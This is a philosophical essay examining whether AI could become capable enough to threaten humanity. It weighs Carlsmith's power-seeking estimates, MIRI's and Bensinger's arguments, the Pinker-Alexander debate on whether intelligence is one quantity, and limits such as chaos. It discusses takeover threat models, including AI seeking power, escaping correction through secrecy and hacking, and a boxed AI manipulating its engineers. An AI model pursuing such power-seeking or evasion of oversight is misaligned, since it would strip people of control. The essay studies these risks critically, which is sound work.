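Yudkowsky also holds that AGI "will not be upper-bounded by human ability or human learning speed". That would let AI exceed us, but it could do so without having "sufficiently high" powers. Carlsmith distinguishes "better than human" from "arbitrarily capable" and thinks power-seeking systems could fall at many points in between. He is also cautious about the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on humans because humans are cleverer. He points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate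 of mice.

### Human-level science as the threshold

Bensinger was answering David Chalmers, who had asked for a standard statement of the argument with premises and a conclusion. Instead of "sufficiently advanced", he used "STEM-level AGI", after the initials of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Such a system has "the basic mental machinery" it needs to reason about every hard science roughly as well as people do. In outline, his argument runs:

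1. By default, STEM-level AGIs that understand their situation and don't value human survival will want to kill all humans if they can.
2. By default, they won't value human survival.
3. By default, developers will scale early STEM-level AGIs to the point where they understand their situation and can kill all humans.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come first, these defaults make it very likely that early STEM-level AGI will kill everyone.
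5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first.

The third premise, the capability premise, explicitly includes the most disputed ability. This makes it a large claim, but not a circular one, because it could be false. Bensinger lists ways it could fail. Human minds might have something special that lets them do science, there might be no way to use intelligence to take over the world, or early systems might not be clever enough to find one.

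Its weakness is that it has little support. Bensinger admits that MIRI "has never written a canonical" argument for expecting STEM-level AGI to be very powerful, and he refers readers to scattered sources, including Yudkowsky and Soares. He has better evidence for the related claim that many developers would soon have the technology, since rivals matched GPT-3 and ChatGPT in far less than ten years, but this doesn't show how powerful the technology would be.

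Bensinger also concedes that "basic mental machinery" is vague, and that some people might think GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, already had it. As an alternative that would be easier to check, he suggests AI that can match smart humans across all the work of one hard science. The argument then also needs such a system to generalise to the other sciences and to any topic people can reason about. Bensinger expects that it could, and he may well be right, but this is a prediction about how abilities go together and doesn't follow from the definition.

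### MIRI's "no ceiling" claim

MIRI's *The Problem*, published on its website in February 2025 and on the forum LessWrong that August, defends the capability premise more fully. Its first key point is that AI capabilities have no ceiling at human level. MIRI expects AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones.

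The definition is as demanding as Good's, but MIRI gives reasons to think people could build something that meets it. Modern transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Computers can have far more working memory than people. Adding ten times the computing power may only require connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the birth canal limits the size of human brains. Developers can also redesign software quickly, and AI systems might eventually redesign themselves. A doubter can check most of these facts, so the argument is not circular.

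MIRI argues that AI tends to spend little or no time at the level of top professionals, and gives the board game Go as an example. It writes that within about a year, AI went from never having beaten even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of human games or strategy and became better than any human player in three days.

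AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can surpass the people who built it at a task without learning from human examples. It is weaker evidence about how long machines will take to develop other abilities. The rules of Go are fixed and fit in a short program, so a computer can play millions of games against itself without interacting with the outside world. Every game ends with a clear result, and the opponent improves along with the player. Even among board games, the pace has varied. A computer beat a chess grandmaster in a tournament game in 1988, but none beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

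The essay *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* argues that DeepMind's quick progress in many domains, without building a new architecture from scratch each time, showed that its learning algorithms were already impressively general. This argument has some merit. MuZero, a later DeepMind system that Carlsmith mentions, learned its own model of chess, Go, shogi and Atari video games and used it to plan. In mathematics and programming, as in these games, a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Rapid progress past human level is therefore more plausible there than in work where results come slowly, such as testing a drug or running a country. Carlsmith notes that a system trying to improve itself may need trial and error, some of it limited by the speed of feedback from the real world.

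MIRI's evidence also better supports the claim that AI can surpass human level than the claim that it won't pause there. AI could spend several years near human level before going beyond it. MIRI thinks a long pause is unlikely, but a commenter on the LessWrong version of *The problem* thought that even three years of working with near-human AGIs would matter, and estimated that this would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

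### From every ability to one system

Go, protein structures and arithmetic are different abilities, and different programs surpassed us at them. Someone who concludes from such a record that one system could surpass us at everything has made a quantifier shift, a mistake about the order of "every" and "some". Compare two claims:

- For every ability, some system could have it.
- Some one system could have every ability.

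In symbols, with *a* for abilities and *s* for systems, the first is ∀*a* ∃*s* Has(*s*, *a*) and the second is ∃*s* ∀*a* Has(*s*, *a*). The second implies the first, but not the other way around. For example, the marathon and weightlifting each have a world record holder, but no one holds both records, because training for one sport makes an athlete worse at the other.

Good starts by supposing a machine that has every intellectual ability, so he doesn't make this mistake. MIRI's argument comes closer to it, since it moves from games and proteins to AI that surpasses us "in all capacities", but it includes an intermediate stage in which a system can perform the full range of cognitive tasks that the smartest humans can. If developers build such a system, its speed and memory could improve its performance at many tasks at once. The Go examples don't help show that developers will build one.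 Evidence for that would have to come from systems that are good at many things, such as language models, rather than from a collection of specialized systems.

The gap is smaller for software than for athletes. A programmer can link a chess program to a translator and a protein predictor, and the combined system has all three abilities. Carlsmith allows for this by counting many small systems working together as one AI system. But the combined system may still be unable to decide when to use each ability, or to build a plan that depends on all of them. This matters more for loss of control than for chess or translation, because an AI system trying to take control would have to combine secrecy, hacking and long-term planning.

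A risk argument doesn't require AI to have "every ability." If three or four abilities would be enough to escape correction, its defender only has to show that one system, or several acting together, could have those. Proving that no machine will ever be the best at everything would rule out Good's ultraintelligent machine, and perhaps MIRI's superintelligence, but not systems with those few abilities.

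The same shift can affect claims about safeguards. Even if every safeguard has some level of ability that would defeat it, it doesn't follow that a single level would defeat all safeguards, including those not yet invented. Carlsmith thinks the success of a power-seeking AI system depends on the strength of its opposition as well as its own ability. He expects that by the time such systems exist, people would have much better ways to detect and contain bad behaviour, some of them powered by AI. The threshold for "sufficiently advanced" could therefore rise as AI improves.

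### What the brain proves

Critics sometimes suggest that human-level AI may be impossible in principle. The usual reply starts with the brain:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. It can do science, make long-term plans and persuade people.
3. So some physical system can do these things.
4. Nothing we know of reserves these abilities for systems that evolved.
5. So people could, in principle, build a machine that does them.

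The third step is secure if one accepts that brains produce human abilities, and it passes the independent-reason test because everyone in the debate already knows that people have those abilities. The fourth step is less certain, but a critic who rejects it should be able to say what evolution can put into matter that engineers cannot. The argument is a strong answer to "machines could never do this", but its conclusion is only that such machines are possible. The chance that people will build them, P(C), could still be small.

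The argument doesn't show when such a machine would be built or how much energy it would need. The human brain was already evidence for the argument when Good made his forecast in the 1960s, but the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Carlsmith puts the brain's power use at about 20 watts, and MIRI acknowledges that computers are currently far less energy-efficient. A machine that matched one scientist but needed its own power station would confirm the philosophers' argument without changing the world much.

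The brain partly supports the quantifier shift. One brain can learn physics, languages and politics, so at least some broad combination of abilities fits into a single system. Bensinger adds that evolution never selected our ancestors for astrophysics or advanced mathematics, which suggests that whatever lets us do them is quite general. But no human is the best physicist, hacker and politician alive, so the human example leaves open whether one system can be outstanding at all the things it can do competently.

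The claim that AI could exceed human level needs an additional argument. The standard one is that the brain's limits come from biology rather than physics. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food. Carlsmith adds that its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and that signals travel along them at no more than a few hundred metres a second. Machines can escape all of these limits. An essay in Skeptic similarly argues that artificial minds could be much larger and faster than ours and that, all else being equal, we should expect them to solve problems much better.

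The condition "all else being equal" is important because faster parts don't automatically make a mind faster by the same factor. Carlsmith cites a computer clock speed of about 2 billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster than a neuron fires. But the brain has at least 100 trillion connections working at the same time. If each passed 100 signals a second, the total would be 10 quadrillion signals a second, and matching it would take 5 million processors that each handled one signal per cycle. Real chips do many operations per cycle, so the figure is only an illustration.

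Still, because evolution had to work within such tight limits, it is very likely physically possible to improve on human thinking. But we can't tell from the brain how large an improvement is possible, or whether it would be enough for an AI to take control from people who are trying to keep it.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith wrote his report while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He named three properties instead of using the terms "superintelligence" or "AGI". A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, political strategy, hacking or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model represents with reasonable accuracy what gaining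 or keeping power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls a system with all three an APS system, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

This is a list reading, though an imprecise one, because he doesn't specify how many powerful tasks are enough. He deliberately set a low threshold that includes some systems that might not be very threatening. He hadn't heard of a good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubted that one exists.

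He then estimated the probability of each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming the earlier claims were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of a catastrophe by this route. The last column repeats the calculation for a sceptic who gives APS systems only a 10 percent chance but accepts the other five figures.

| Claim | Carlsmith's original estimate | Running product | Running product for the sceptic |
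|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 10% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 8% |
| Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 3.2% |
| Some of those in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 2.1% |
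| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 0.83% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.79% |

The first row is a capability premise that Carlsmith estimated instead of assuming, and he argued for it less than for any other row. He relied mainly on earlier work by Open Philanthropy and on a few outside forecasts. A model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, based on the brain and on trends in machine learning, gave a more than 65 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 54 percent chance of human-machine parity by 2040. Experts surveyed in 2017 gave a median chance of more than 30 or more than 50 percent, depending on the question, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people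 by 2066. When asked instead about the full automation of labour by the same year, they gave a chance of 3 or 10 percent.

Answers that change so much with the wording are poor evidence for any exact figure, and Carlsmith says they shouldn't carry much weight. But they are the right kind of evidence, because even someone who thinks that people will always keep control of AI can use the same surveys and trends to estimate when advanced systems will arrive. Respondents to later surveys gave earlier dates. Bales and colleagues report that in a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance of superhuman general-purpose AI by 2047. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also treats the arrival of the relevant systems as a precondition with its own evidence, separate from claims about their goals.

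Carlsmith thought that a figure below 10 percent for the first claim would be "weirdly confident", and argued that the difficulty of forecasting doesn't justify assuming that the chance is very low. Lowering the figure from 65 to 10 percent cuts the final risk from about 5 percent to about 0.8 percent. Danaher suggested that a 5 or 10 percent risk of extinction might be enough to deserve attention. The original total reaches the lower of those levels, and the reduced total falls well short of both, but it is still about 1 chance in 125. To bring the total below one in a million by disputing the capability premise alone, a sceptic would have to put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at about 1 in 80,000, which doubts about the evidence for 65 percent can't justify.

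The sceptic also has to use the same definition in every claim. Replacing APS systems with machines that do everything better than people would set a higher bar than Carlsmith's and so lower the first figure. But systems that powerful would presumably be harder to stop, so the 40 percent in his fifth claim, the chance that they end up disempowering humanity, would have to rise.

He had doubts about the later claims too. Companies might find that collections of specialised systems do the work without planning or strategic awareness. Ordinary testing might reveal many problems before release, and early accidents might lead governments to act. Even $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far from the loss of all human power. He also warned that people may struggle to imagine that the earlier claims have come true when they estimate the later ones, and that adding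 more steps to an argument tends to lower the total probability. His total was a lower bound for power-seeking AI as a whole, because catastrophes could happen in ways that don't fit all six claims, for example if a system that doesn't count as APS seeks power anyway.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent but left the original six figures in the report. Greater confidence in AI progress can explain only part of the increase, because even if APS systems were certain to become possible by 2070, his other five figures would multiply to only 7.9 percent. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later steps, or given more weight to catastrophes that the six claims leave out.

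## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can keep rising

Carlsmith listed the abilities he had in mind, but many people talk about AI as though intelligence were a single quantity, like temperature, that a machine could have more and more of. The phrase "sufficiently advanced" encourages this. "Sufficiently hot" makes sense because temperature has a scale, and water boils at a point on it. If intelligence has no such scale, it is unclear what "sufficiently advanced" means.

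Some claims about AI do require intelligence to be a quantity. In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, cites Altman as an example and argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He notes that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 expert definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed.

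One model is more able than another if it can do everything the other can and more, and showing this doesn't require measuring intelligence on a single scale. When each model is better at something, the overall ranking depends on how much each ability counts, which test scores don't determine. Suppose model A scores 9 out of 10 in mathematics and 3 in judging research, while model B scores 6 and 7. If both subjects count equally, B wins by 6.5 to 6. If mathematics counts for 70 percent, A wins by 7.2 to 6.3.

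A danger threshold doesn't need a single scale either. A pilot has to pass an eye test, a written exam and a flying test, but no one has to combine the results into one score. "Sufficiently advanced" can likewise be read as a list of abilities, so that a system meets the threshold if it is good enough at hacking, planning and deception.

A single scale of intelligence would be more useful for forecasting. If abilities rise together, progress in mathematics is a reason to expect progress in hacking. Otherwise, a defender of the capability premise needs separate evidence for each dangerous ability. The dispute over whether intelligence is one quantity is therefore mostly about how to estimate P(C).

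### Pinker's mechanism

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for years that intelligence is not a single quantity. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange on the blog of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI, Pinker proposed that intelligence is "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". By this definition, whether a strategy is intelligent depends on the goal and the environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules can fail under college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will build "better and better gadgets" rather than an all-purpose superintelligence.

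He also complained that definitions of AGI are either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" unexplained, and the mystical ones describe a power to solve any problem. He added that no logician had ever set out what general intelligence would consist of.

On that last point he was wrong. Legg and Hutter had published a formal definition in 2007, and it starts from much the same idea as Pinker's own. They score an agent π by how well it does in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

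Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ

V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The formula gives each agent a single number, something Pinker thought nobody could define. But it is no use for measuring intelligence, because no program can compute K in general, and K also depends on the choice of programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a contrived enough choice gives a nearly perfect score to any agent a computer could run. Pinker could fairly say that this supports him, because the ranking depends on which goals and environments the person defining the scale decides to care about.

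Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, so he offered the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours. If it worked with sped-up copies of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth. Such a system is possible in principle if brains are physical and thinking is computation.

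Aaronson imagined an AI as good as Einstein and then sped it up. Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein's solution for world peace was a world government, and Pinker argued that producing that advice in seconds wouldn't make it any better. He added that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching through them a thousand times faster barely helps, and the important thing is knowing where to look. Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because he had already supposed that the AI was as good as Einstein at knowing where to look before he sped it up.

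Aaronson is right about the search. His example also describes a system that would matter enormously, without putting intelligence on a scale. Pinker's joke about world government shows that this system would be bad at some things, which Aaronson could readily accept.

A month later, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman. He argued that anyone can imagine Superman and would recognise him on sight, but there is no physiology called "superpower" that athletes on steroids have a little of and people from Krypton have a lot of. Aaronson replied that this was a different objection. He argued that if we would recognise a superintelligence on sight, the idea makes sense, and the question is whether anyone can build one. He saw no reason to think human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

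The argument resumed in September 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Alexander had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate, calling such events a spectator sport, and answered in writing. He objected to treating intelligence as "a quantity of power" that people extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to clever humans, and then to an omniscient AI. He wrote that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Two months later he discussed the subject at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in Rand's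 voice, gives him a point for calling intelligence a mechanism rather than an elixir, but deducts half a point for needing fifty pages.

Neither Good's ultraintelligent machine nor Carlsmith's APS systems would need to be omniscient, so arguments against omniscience don't rule them out. A mechanism that is good at only some problems may still be good at the dangerous ones.

### Alexander's reply

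Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered by appealing to common sense. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, even if one can quibble over the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that models will at some point become more intelligent than humans. He said his argument needed nothing more philosophically dubious than that, and he reminded Pinker of some doubts about earlier models that had since proved wrong.

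The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-6 is safe enough, because the later model is better at nearly everything anyone has tried. But AI could keep improving without ever passing us, just as the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 keeps rising but never passes 1. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling reason to think this will happen just below the human level or at any other particular point. This is a good answer to someone who is sure that AI will stop short of us, but a weaker argument that it won't, because we can't infer that the limit is high from not knowing where it is.

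Alexander then responded to the claim that intelligence is many things. Pinker himself has defended the idea that human mental abilities correlate, a pattern psychologists call the general factor, or *g*. Alexander argued that the same pattern appears among rats, across animal species and among AI models. If he is right, intelligence behaves like one quantity in practice even if it consists of many mechanisms.

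### What a general factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found the same pattern across nearly every mental test they tried. People with large vocabularies, for example, are on average also better at remembering strings of digits and spotting patterns in shapes. Psychologists summarize this pattern with a single score, called the general factor, that captures as much as possible of what the tests have in common.

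The arithmetic is simple if every pair of tests has the same correlation r. With k tests, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between people, accounts for this share of all the variation:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If ten tests are unrelated, a single "general" score accounts for 10 percent of the variation in results, no more than any one test does. If each pair of tests correlates at 0.4, the general score accounts for 46 percent, which is close to the usual figure for people. So the general factor, *g*, is real in the sense that knowing some of a person's scores helps to predict the rest, but more than half of the variation is specific to particular tests.

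The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor in test scores doesn't require a general cause. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 independent mechanisms and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 mechanisms, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. These correlations produce a strong general factor, even though the mind in this example has no general ability.

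Pinker can therefore believe in *g* and in mechanisms without contradicting himself. He compared *g* to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. In his second exchange with Aaronson, he compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines tend to have better sound systems too, but nobody would design a supercar by extrapolating the rating. He also pointed out that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ, computers had it in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall digits far better than any person. This is his best evidence, because it shows that an ability that correlates with others in people can exist alone in a program.

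### Rats, primates and self-control

The animal studies that Alexander cites are more mixed than he suggests. The one that supports him best is *The Evolution of Primate General and Cultural Intelligence* (2011), by Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland. They counted reports in the scientific literature of five kinds of behaviour in 62 primate species: inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food, and deceiving one another. They then adjusted for complications such as scientists watching chimpanzees far more than they watch most monkeys. The five counts were correlated across species, and the combined score also correlated with brain size and performance in laboratory learning tasks. This is decent evidence for a general factor across primate species, though it partly depends on what field workers thought worth writing up.

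*The Evolution of Self-Control*, a 2014 study by Evan MacLean and colleagues, tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, the animal saw food inside a transparent tube and had to go round to the open end instead of bumping into the plastic. In the other, it watched an experimenter hide food in the same place several times and then had to notice when the food was hidden somewhere else. Species with larger brains did better. Alexander describes the study as extending "something similar" to birds, but it measured something narrower. Both tasks test the ability to resist an impulse, so they can't show that all abilities are correlated. Alexander also sums up the research as confirming that chimpanzees are smarter than mice or ants, which is surely true, but neither of these studies included ants.

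Evidence from individual animals is weaker still. In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities and found an average of 0.185. By the formula above, ten tests that correlated at that level would give a general factor covering about 27 percent of the variation, much less than in people.

### General factors in AI benchmarks

Test scores correlate far more strongly across AI models. In 2023, David Ilić analysed the scores of 1,232 language models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found that a general factor accounted for 85 percent of the variation. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one component accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between publicly available models on standard tests. Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and thought that three factors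 fitted better: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

Alexander could reasonably cite these figures as support, but a sample of language models is very unlike a sample of people because it mixes small, old models with large, new ones. Any abilities that improve with size and date will therefore correlate with each other. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children aged five to fifteen, because older children have bigger feet and more schooling. Alexander's own comparison has the same problem, since it runs from GPT-2 to GPT-6.

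Forecasters may not need to know whether a single underlying intelligence exists. If computing power improves every ability at once, more of it should keep improving them either way. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, the main component of benchmark scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. But in that case the general factor reflects a method of training, and it could weaken if the method changed. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade, which could push mathematics and programming ahead of other abilities. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found a large general component in benchmark scores and a second component that it named "Claudiness", because it matched the profile of Anthropic's models, which were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. Epoch left open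 whether the general component arises because skills transfer or because developers work on all the benchmarks at once.

If skills transfer, an AI system might become good at deception without anyone training it to deceive. If systems instead improve at many skills because developers work on each one, we should expect them to be good at hacking only where somebody wants that, which is not very reassuring.

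Even a strong correlation allows exceptions. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.8 across models, and a model is two standard deviations above average at the first (better than about 98 percent of models, if scores follow a bell curve). Its expected score on the second is 1.6 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of 0.6. The model will probably be good at both, but occasionally one will be excellent at the first and ordinary at the second. A correlation also compares models only with one another, so the best model at a task may still be too bad at it to be useful.

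An ability that no model has yet is harder to predict from a general factor. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so their correlation with any other test is undefined. For example, there are no data on how the ability to take over a power grid against determined opposition correlates with the ability to write sonnets. One can still break the new ability into parts that models have already shown, such as finding software flaws, and argue from those, but knowing that a general factor exists doesn't explain how the parts combine.

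### Chalmers's argument without a scale

In *The Singularity*, the 2010 paper that Thorstad criticised, David Chalmers first argues that human-level AI would lead to AI far more intelligent than humans. He then concedes that intelligence may not be a single thing, or may not be the same thing in people and machines, and rebuilds the argument without relying on the concept of intelligence.

The new version needs two capacities, G and H, and three assumptions.

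1. G is self-amplifying, which means that a system with more of G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G.
2. People can create systems with more of G than people have.
3. H is something we care about, and large enough increases in G always bring some increase in H.

If all three hold and nothing interferes, G explodes, and H does too as a result. In Chalmers's example, G is the ability to program and H is some kind of reasoning. He adds that the two need to be linked in only one type of system, provided people build that type. G can also lead to H indirectly. For example, a brilliant programmer who isn't happy might still be able to create happy systems.

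This removes the need for a scale of intelligence, but the word "proportionately" still requires a scale for G. If each generation has 10 percent more of G than the one before, the fiftieth successor has about 117 times as much as the first generation. If the gain is 10 percent at first and halves every time, G never rises by more than about 21 percent in total. But the choice of units can turn one pattern into another. When a score doubles every generation, its logarithm rises by only a fixed amount each time. A definite claim about growth therefore needs a G with natural units that can be measured, such as the number of months a system needs to produce a better successor.

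Chalmers lists three kinds of obstacle. Structural obstacles would stop G from amplifying itself. We may already be near the limit of what is possible, we may be unable to build systems that surpass us, or returns may diminish, which is roughly Thorstad's objection. Correlation obstacles would let G rise without increasing the capacities we care about. Manifestation obstacles, which he thought the most serious, would keep systems from using capacities they have. These are either motivational, because people or machines may not want to build successors or may prevent others from doing so, or circumstantial, such as disasters and resource shortages.

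This list already includes Pinker's case against superintelligence, as a correlation obstacle. If every ability is its own mechanism, better programming need not bring better strategy or persuasion. Chalmers has no proof that it will, and he acknowledges that the question isn't trivial. But Pinker still has to argue that programming ability in particular won't amplify itself, or won't bring the dangerous abilities with it, because denying that intelligence is a quantity doesn't answer this form of the argument.

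### One word for two kinds of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the word "intelligence" causes a different problem. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), they say the standard risk argument has two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, so a superintelligence might have making paperclips as its only goal.

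Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in the claim that AI will far surpass us and in the orthogonality thesis. To far surpass us, AI would need general intelligence of the human sort, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. But the orthogonality thesis, they argue, is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a fixed goal. One of their examples is a machine whose goal is to win at Go. To pose the risk, it must think far beyond the board and realise that it can't win if someone switches it off and that killing people might help. Yet it must never think that winning at Go hardly matters. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why it would have the first kind of thought and not the second.

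If they are right, the standard argument equivocates on "intelligence". If the word means the same in both premises, they think at least one premise is false. They grant that merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

The simplest reply is to use the instrumental meaning of intelligence throughout, as Bostrom already does. He means something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The first premise requires breadth, which is different from reflecting on one's goals. A system that can plan in physics, finance and computer security has plenty of breadth. It would also have to revise its subgoals all the time, dropping any that had stopped being useful, but it could do that while keeping its final goal.

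The other reply grants that the system can reflect on its goals. Olle Häggström defended the standard argument against Müller and Cannon in a 2021 paper, and Leonard Dung argued in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024) that a superintelligence could still have bad goals. A system can understand the thought that Go doesn't matter without being moved by it, just as many intelligent people have understood why others thought their aims were wicked and pursued them anyway. To judge whether another goal would be better, the system needs a standard, and if its only standard is winning at Go, it will keep that goal.

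Müller and Cannon could answer that a system so unresponsive to reasons isn't really intelligent. That would make their claim true by definition, and the system could still break into computers. They would do better to argue that the skills needed for open-ended planning can't develop unless better goals develop too. This could be true of systems trained on human writing, which is full of moral argument. But a risk argument only requires that *some* capable systems have bad aims, so the correlation between skills and good goals would have to be close to perfect to defeat it.

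### Good at theorems, bad at choosing research

According to Alexander, an internal OpenAI model recently solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Suppose the same model did no better than chance at picking which of two research proposals experts prefer, as some leading models did in 2026. It would then be hard to say how intelligent the model is overall.

This model fits Pinker's view, since it is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others. It is not much of a problem for Alexander's view either, because a correlation across models allows for exceptions, and he could add that the model's successor will probably be better at both. The model does rule out the cruder view that a system better than the best mathematicians must be better than everyone at every intellectual task.

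It makes more sense to ask what a model could do than how intelligent it is. Chalmers's G, for example, can be taken as the ability to create better AI systems. Much of that work is like proving theorems in that a computer can check the result, such as whether new code runs faster. Some of it is choosing which idea to try next, and the effect of bad judgement there depends on how long each try takes. If 5 out of 100 ideas would work, a perfect judge picks one of the five first, while a model choosing at random needs about 17 tries on average. If each try takes an hour, bad judgement adds less than a day and the model could still improve AI quickly, but if each try ties up a data centre for ten weeks, bad judgement adds about three years.

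## What greater intelligence cannot supply by itself

An experiment that occupies a data centre for ten weeks takes ten weeks, however intelligent its designer is. Stories about superintelligence often ignore limits like this. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a typical story, in which engineers talk to an AI they keep locked in a box. The AI makes a remark that causes one of them to use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person she meets. This starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with nanofactories that can kill everyone.

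If a listener asks how the AI could have foreseen all that, the storyteller can always answer that it was very intelligent. The question-begging charge is strong here because the storyteller never lists the AI's abilities and adds a new one whenever the plot needs it.

### Newton and the iPhone

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, made this complaint in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). He began with the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's law that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic". Brooks imagined bringing Isaac Newton to the present and handing him an iPhone. Newton would see it play films and display his own *Principia*, but he would have no idea how it worked, so he wouldn't know its limits either. Knowing nothing about electricity or batteries, he might expect the phone to work forever,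 as a prism does. He might also wonder whether it could turn lead into gold.

Brooks thought people talk about AGI in the same way. When he expressed doubts, they told him he did not understand how powerful AGI would be. He replied that this is not an argument, and that nobody can refute a claim about a technology that has become magical.

He was right about that reply. But Newton's ignorance could lead him to underestimate the phone as well as overestimate it. He would probably not have guessed that it could let him talk to someone in China, so not knowing a machine's limits is no reason to assume they are low. Newton could also have tested some of his guesses without understanding the phone, by leaving it on overnight.

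We can't test a machine that doesn't exist yet, but we already know a few limits that apply to every machine. We can test a story about superintelligence against those limits once its author specifies what the system would have to predict, calculate and build.

### Chaos

The tone-of-voice story depends on prediction. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson argued that the laws of physics limit what even a mind with unlimited thinking power could predict. They reasoned that no mind can know the position of everything exactly, and that small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. They were replying to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in the universe and could calculate the whole future from it.

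The doubling map is a simple example of chaos. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop any whole number in front of the decimal point:

x(next) = 2x mod 1

Repeatedly doubling a number and keeping only the fractional part turns 0.3 into 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. If the measurement of the starting number is off by *e*, the error after *n* steps is *e* × 2ⁿ, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches about a half. A measurement accurate to one part in a thousand therefore lasts 9 steps, because 0.001 × 2⁹ is about 0.51. Making the measurement a million times more accurate, to one part in a billion, adds only 20 steps, because log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9. Another 20 steps would require another millionfold improvement.

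More intelligence doesn't help here. A child can apply the rule perfectly, and the only thing missing is information about the starting point.

Small errors also grow in real systems. According to AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball*, each time a pinball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disk after 12 bounces. Weather forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days.

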